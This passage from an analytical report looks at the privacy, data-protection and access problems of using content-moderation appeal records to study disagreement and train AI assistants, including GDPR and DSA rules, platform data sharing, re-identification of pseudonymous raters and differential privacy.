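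This is a smaller step than going from moderation to an assistant, because the model learned from replies and then wrote replies for the same kind of community. Gerard and Volkova also warn against treating acceptance as endorsement, since acceptance depends on who has power in a community and who chooses to take part. A reply that fits the norms of an eating disorder forum can still be dangerous advice.

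Researchers could test whether disputes over posts predict disputes over an assistant's answers. They could take 500 posts that divided a panel and 500 that did not, and write a request for each that would lead an assistant to produce something similar. A second panel would judge the assistant's answers without seeing the posts. If it split over 40% of the answers based on divisive posts and 10% of the others, dispute records would be a good guide to which requests a developer should ask people about. The developer would still have to ask, because someone who wants a post left up may want the assistant to decline to produce something like it.

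## Privacy, consent and access to the records

Anyone trying to understand the dispute over Inês's cartoon would want the cartoon, the conversation around it, her explanation and Daniel's complaint. Suppose Daniel writes that he came to Portugal from Nepal, works in the kitchen of the only large hotel in a small seaside town, and started taking medication for anxiety after colleagues passed the cartoon around. His complaint explains the harm far better than a tick beside "hate speech" would. But anyone who knows the town could work out who wrote it and learn about his health.

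Appeals Centre Europe describes a user in Poland who contested Facebook's removal of an image of someone checking for testicular cancer, and a user in Cyprus who won back a Facebook group that discussed the medical merits of prescription drugs. An outsider who linked either record to a name might learn about that person's health.

The most useful fields tend to be the riskiest:

| Field | Use in studying disagreement | What it can expose |
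|---|---|---|
| The post | A new panel can judge it | The author, through the wording or image |
| The surrounding conversation | Shows whether a slur is a quotation | People who never appealed |
| The user's explanation | Separates a misunderstanding from an objection to the rule | Health, religion, sexuality or origin |
| Group membership | Shows whether groups disagree | The same traits, already labelled |
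| The ground for removal | Identifies the rule in dispute | An accusation of a crime |
| A pseudonym used across cases | Separates strict judges from careless ones | A person's whole history, once someone links it to a name |

Accusations are a particular problem in records of successful appeals. If a platform wrongly removes a post as terrorist propaganda and later restores it, a dataset that names the author repeats an accusation the platform has withdrawn.

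### What data-protection law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who can reasonably be identified, so deleting Daniel's name from his complaint would not exempt it. Under the principle of *purpose limitation*, an organisation that collects data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Daniel wrote to get a cartoon taken down, so using his complaint to improve a language model would be a different purpose. The GDPR treats scientific research with proper safeguards as compatible. A university studying whether appeals correct mistakes could rely on this rule much more easily than a company training a commercial model.

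Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexuality, unless an exception applies. One exception is for information that people have manifestly made public themselves. It might cover the politics of a cartoon Inês posted publicly, but not the private explanation in her appeal. Other exceptions cover explicit consent and research under a law with suitable safeguards. Article 10 restricts data about criminal offences.

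People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, though researchers may refuse if erasure would seriously impair their work. A developer can easily delete a record from a dataset, but this doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, said that an AI model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The developer must show that the chance of extracting someone's data from the model, or obtaining it by asking the model questions, is insignificant. The Board accepts that developers can sometimes rely on their "legitimate interests" instead of consent, after weighing those interests against people's rights and reasonable expectations. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, using it later may also be unlawful.

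Users' expectations about who will read their words could matter a great deal for the use of appeal records. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission let Meta go ahead with training AI on adults' public posts, after the company made it easier to object. People who publish a post know that strangers may read it, but hardly anyone who fills in an appeal form expects that.

### What vetted researchers can ask for

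According to the Weizenbaum Institute, Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to platform data. One covers public content, and researchers apply to the platform itself. This route is little help with removals, because removed posts are no longer public, but researchers could use it to collect posts that a platform left up. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta gave researchers inadequate access to public data.

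The other route covers data that platforms do not publish. A national regulator vets the researchers and sends the platform a formal request on their behalf. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure and gives examples of what researchers can request, including "archives or repositories documenting moderated content". The regulation does not mention appeals, but its list is only illustrative and appeal files directly document moderated content, so appeal records very probably qualify. The researchers would have to show that they need the records to study a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to freedom of expression.

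Platforms may interpret their duty to share data narrowly. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data", and argues that platforms take it to mean aggregated, anonymised datasets they have defined in advance. On that reading, researchers would get counts of appeals but not the users' explanations.

The regulation doesn't address training, so it is less clear whether researchers may train a model on the data. But it stops platforms from restricting researchers' use of standard analytical tools unless the regulator's request includes the restriction. A university team could therefore argue that it needs to train a classifier, for example to find out which kinds of appeal reviewers wrongly reject.

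Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, says in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that vetted researchers must use the data solely for the research they applied to do, belong to a research organisation, and declare their independence from relevant commercial interests. An AI company therefore can't use Article 40 to collect training data for a commercial product, and a university can't collect the data for it.

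The hardest case arises when academics train a model for an approved study and then want to release it. They have to publish their results free of charge, but if the model can reproduce parts of someone's appeal, releasing it would also release personal data. They would need to settle this with the regulator before training.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies only to very large platforms and search engines (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, 2025). It therefore does not cover the files of dispute bodies, which can contain both the user's argument and the reviewer's reasons. Reddit was recently designated a very large platform and has until the end of December 2026 to meet the additional duties (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). Vetted researchers may then be able to request records that the public moderation logs leave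 out.

### 602 planned applications and 49 received

Before the portal for researchers' data access applications opened on 28 October 2025, the Irish regulator asked researchers about their plans. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next* reports that 103 of them expected to file a total of 602 applications in the first 12 months. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The rate researchers predicted would have produced about 335 by then.

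A Commission official said in Brandstätter (2026), *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, that none of the 49 applications had produced any data by then. Four months later, regulators had still not approved any application for non-public data, according to Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search*, which reports on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Bruns also notes that researchers need a separate application for each platform, so the 602 planned applications may have represented far fewer projects.

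One rejected application asked for some of the records that a study of disputes would need. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's request for TikTok data after the 2024 Romanian presidential election. The team asked for posts that users had reported, TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines, and data on paid political content. They applied on the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 on five of seven counts.

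The team failed to prove to the Irish regulator that its members worked at universities because the documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. Other objections concerned the conflict between research and privacy. The regulator wanted stronger proof of data security, a better justification for the data and time frames, and a clearer account of what the team would publish given the data-protection concerns.

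Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to treat an application for data access as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They also doubt that ordinary academic publishing suits the most sensitive data, because peer reviewers could not see the evidence. A study of appeals would have the same problem. If researchers reported that content moderators often misread migrants' jokes, readers would want to see the jokes, but the researchers could not show them even to peer reviewers.

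Successful applicants may also have a long wait. The regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application and can take longer in justified cases. A platform can then ask for changes to the request and, if it disagrees with the regulator's response, propose mediation. If the regulator agrees to take part, mediation can take up to another 65 working days. The European Commission says a platform's commercial concerns should not automatically block access, though they may lead to stricter security conditions.

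### YouTube and Appeals Centre Europe

Platforms have also cited privacy as a reason not to share content with dispute bodies. By the end of August 2025, Appeals Centre Europe had received 343 eligible disputes about YouTube and decided 29 of them. YouTube had sent it no content. The Centre's reviewers used links from users to judge 16 posts that were still online, and disagreed with YouTube about eight. The other 13 decisions were defaults. The Centre concluded that YouTube's users in the EU were "being denied meaningful access" to outside review.

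YouTube strongly disputed the findings. A spokesperson said in a story in Columbia Gorge News that the Centre "has not put in place the privacy safeguards necessary" for YouTube to share the user data.

YouTube's concern about sharing removed videos was reasonable. The videos may show children, patients or other people who never agreed to appear in them, and a dispute body that stores thousands of them needs good security. But a creator who disputes the removal of her own video is asking an outsider to look at it. If YouTube withholds the video to protect her privacy, she can't get the review she requested.

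Meta had already partly solved this by letting users generate a reference number to give to a dispute body. In many cases, Meta can then find the content automatically and share it. Giving the number also shows that the user wants the review. This helps less when someone like Daniel complains about another person's post, because the post's author hasn't asked for a review. But while the post remains public, reviewers can follow a link to it.

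The later figures suggest that missing safeguards were not the only obstacle. Appeals Centre Europe reported in May 2026 that it had finalised a data-sharing agreement with YouTube and received its first pieces of content. But Google sent two of the more than 850 items requested in the year to September 2026, so apparently nothing followed that first delivery. Google's total may include services other than YouTube. YouTube says that comments fall outside the DSA, which could account for some of the missing content.

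Meta's reference numbers have not solved the problem of getting content in disputes over suspended accounts. In the year to March 2026, Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes, though Appeals Centre Europe has since reported some improvement.

### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

Community Notes avoids some of these problems because X publishes the ratings under pseudonyms, although a long list of ratings can identify a person as reliably as a name.

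Suppose a colleague watches Inês rate a note on her phone. The median note has 37 ratings, so the colleague has narrowed more than a million raters to about 37. If he knows of a second note she rated, often only one pseudonym will appear on both lists. The most active volunteers rate many of the same notes, so he might need a third or fourth. He can then look up how she rated notes on Gaza, vaccines and immigration.

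This kind of attack has already worked on film ratings. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov studied subscribers' ratings that Netflix had released without names. They found that an attacker who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings, and their dates to within two weeks, could single out that subscriber's record 99% of the time, even if two of the ratings were wrong.

The scoring model makes identification more harmful. X doesn't ask volunteers about their politics, but anyone can run the published code to place each pseudonym on a scale that runs roughly from left to right. Once someone links the pseudonym to Inês, that position becomes an estimate of her political opinions, which Article 9 protects.

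X could give each volunteer a new pseudonym for every topic, so that an attacker who found her ratings of notes on scams would not also find her ratings of notes on vaccines. But researchers could then no longer follow the same raters across topics, which Andreou and Sirivianos had to do to predict how people rated notes on COVID.

Leaving out usernames offers even less protection when the text is public. Kaffee and colleagues omitted editors' names from their dataset of Wikipedia deletion discussions, but a reader can probably find the signed original of a comment by searching Wikipedia for a sentence from it.

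### Posts that their authors deleted

When a moderator removes a post, its author may still want people to see it, whereas an author who deletes a post presumably does not. Datasets easily mix these two kinds of post. Chandrasekharan and colleagues collected removed Reddit comments, and other researchers have since reused the collection. If someone regretted one of those comments and closed their account, the saved copy would not disappear.

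Honouring every deletion would protect authors but could distort the evidence. Suppose 100 people post cartoons about migrants and 100 post complaints about parking. Threats lead 40 of the cartoonists to delete their posts, while only five of the people complaining about parking delete theirs. A researcher who drops all deleted posts would lose 40% of the material on the more divisive subject. However, keeping the deleted cartoons would be worse for the threatened cartoonists.

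A platform could reduce the distortion by reporting how many posts authors had deleted in each category, without sharing the text. The researcher could then give the remaining cartoons more weight, although the deleted ones may have been the most provocative.

Deletion is also easier with one of the training methods than with the others. If a system consults a library of past cases, its developer can delete Inês's entry and the system will stop retrieving it. Removing the influence of her cartoon from a model trained on it could require retraining the model.

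### What the safeguards cost

*Aggregation*, or publishing totals instead of individual cases, exposes the least. But readers can't tell from totals which posts divided people, and totals can still reveal information about small groups. If a platform reports 103 appeals, 100 of them from Portuguese speakers, and hides the number for the only other language group, readers can still work out that the other group filed three.

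*Redaction* removes identifying details but keeps the cases. It works well for a shop that lost a listing over a missing certificate, because the shop's name is irrelevant to the dispute. Daniel's complaint is harder to redact, because without the hotel, the kitchen and his origins, little remains except that he found the cartoon hurtful. Inês's cartoon would be harder still, because a panel has to see the joke to judge it.

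A *secure research room*, which may be a remote computer system, lets researchers analyse complete records without taking them away. Under the delegated regulation, a regulator that requires such a room must obtain evidence that its operator gives each researcher a personal login, logs access and provides enough computing power. A secure room is probably the best option for linking appeals to decisions or searching the files for hard cases. However, the experiment that would best test appeal records needs about 1,800 ordinary people, not vetted researchers, to judge removed posts. Either the people who wrote the posts would have to agree to let the panel see them, or the researchers would need another legal basis and permission to show the posts outside the room.

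Platforms could ask for consent when users appeal. Meta has to add a text box to its appeal form anyway, and could put two unticked boxes beneath it, one allowing academic research and the other allowing AI training. The form should make clear that neither answer affects the appeal. Otherwise, some users will agree because they think it will help them win. Users would also need a way to change their answers later.

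Requiring consent brings back selection bias. Suppose 1,000 people appeal over political jokes and 1,000 over accounts of migration, and 40% of the first group agree to share their files but only 10% of the second. The shared dataset then contains 400 jokes and 100 accounts of migration. If the total number of appeals on each subject were published, researchers could correct the balance between subjects, but not for any differences between the 100 people who agreed to share accounts of migration and the 900 who didn't. Users can also consent only for themselves, not for the people who replied to them.

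*Differential privacy* protects people by adding random noise to published results. The strength of this protection depends on a privacy parameter, $\varepsilon$. Any result can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with one person's data included as without it, and vice versa. With $\varepsilon = 1$, that factor is about 2.7, so a published count gives an outsider only limited evidence of whether a particular person appealed.

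If each person contributes one record, a platform can protect a count by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks sharply at zero. The standard deviation of the noise is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon} \approx 1.4$$

An error of 1.4 is about 0.014% of a count of 10,000 appeals, but nearly half of a count of 3. About 22% of the time, the published figure for the smaller count would be off by more than 1.5, which is half the true number. The noise is the same size for every group, so small groups lose the most accuracy. In a study of disagreement, those may be the groups researchers know least about.

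The noise added to protect privacy must grow if one person can contribute many records. To hide all 4,600 ratings from one of the busiest Community Notes raters in a single count, X would need noise with a standard deviation of about 6,500. Capping the number of ratings each person contributes would make more sense, and would also stop a few enthusiasts from dominating the results.

Publishing more tables also makes each one less accurate. If a person can appear in 20 tables and the platform wants to keep the total privacy parameter at 1, it can give each table 0.05. The standard deviation of the noise then rises to about 28, which would obscure a count of 3.

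Pooling several years of appeals would reduce the relative error in counts for small groups. If three people from a community appeal each year, and nobody appeals twice, a single five-year count would be 15. With the original noise of 1.4, the typical error falls from nearly half of the count to about 9%, but researchers have to wait five years and can't see whether anything changed during that time.
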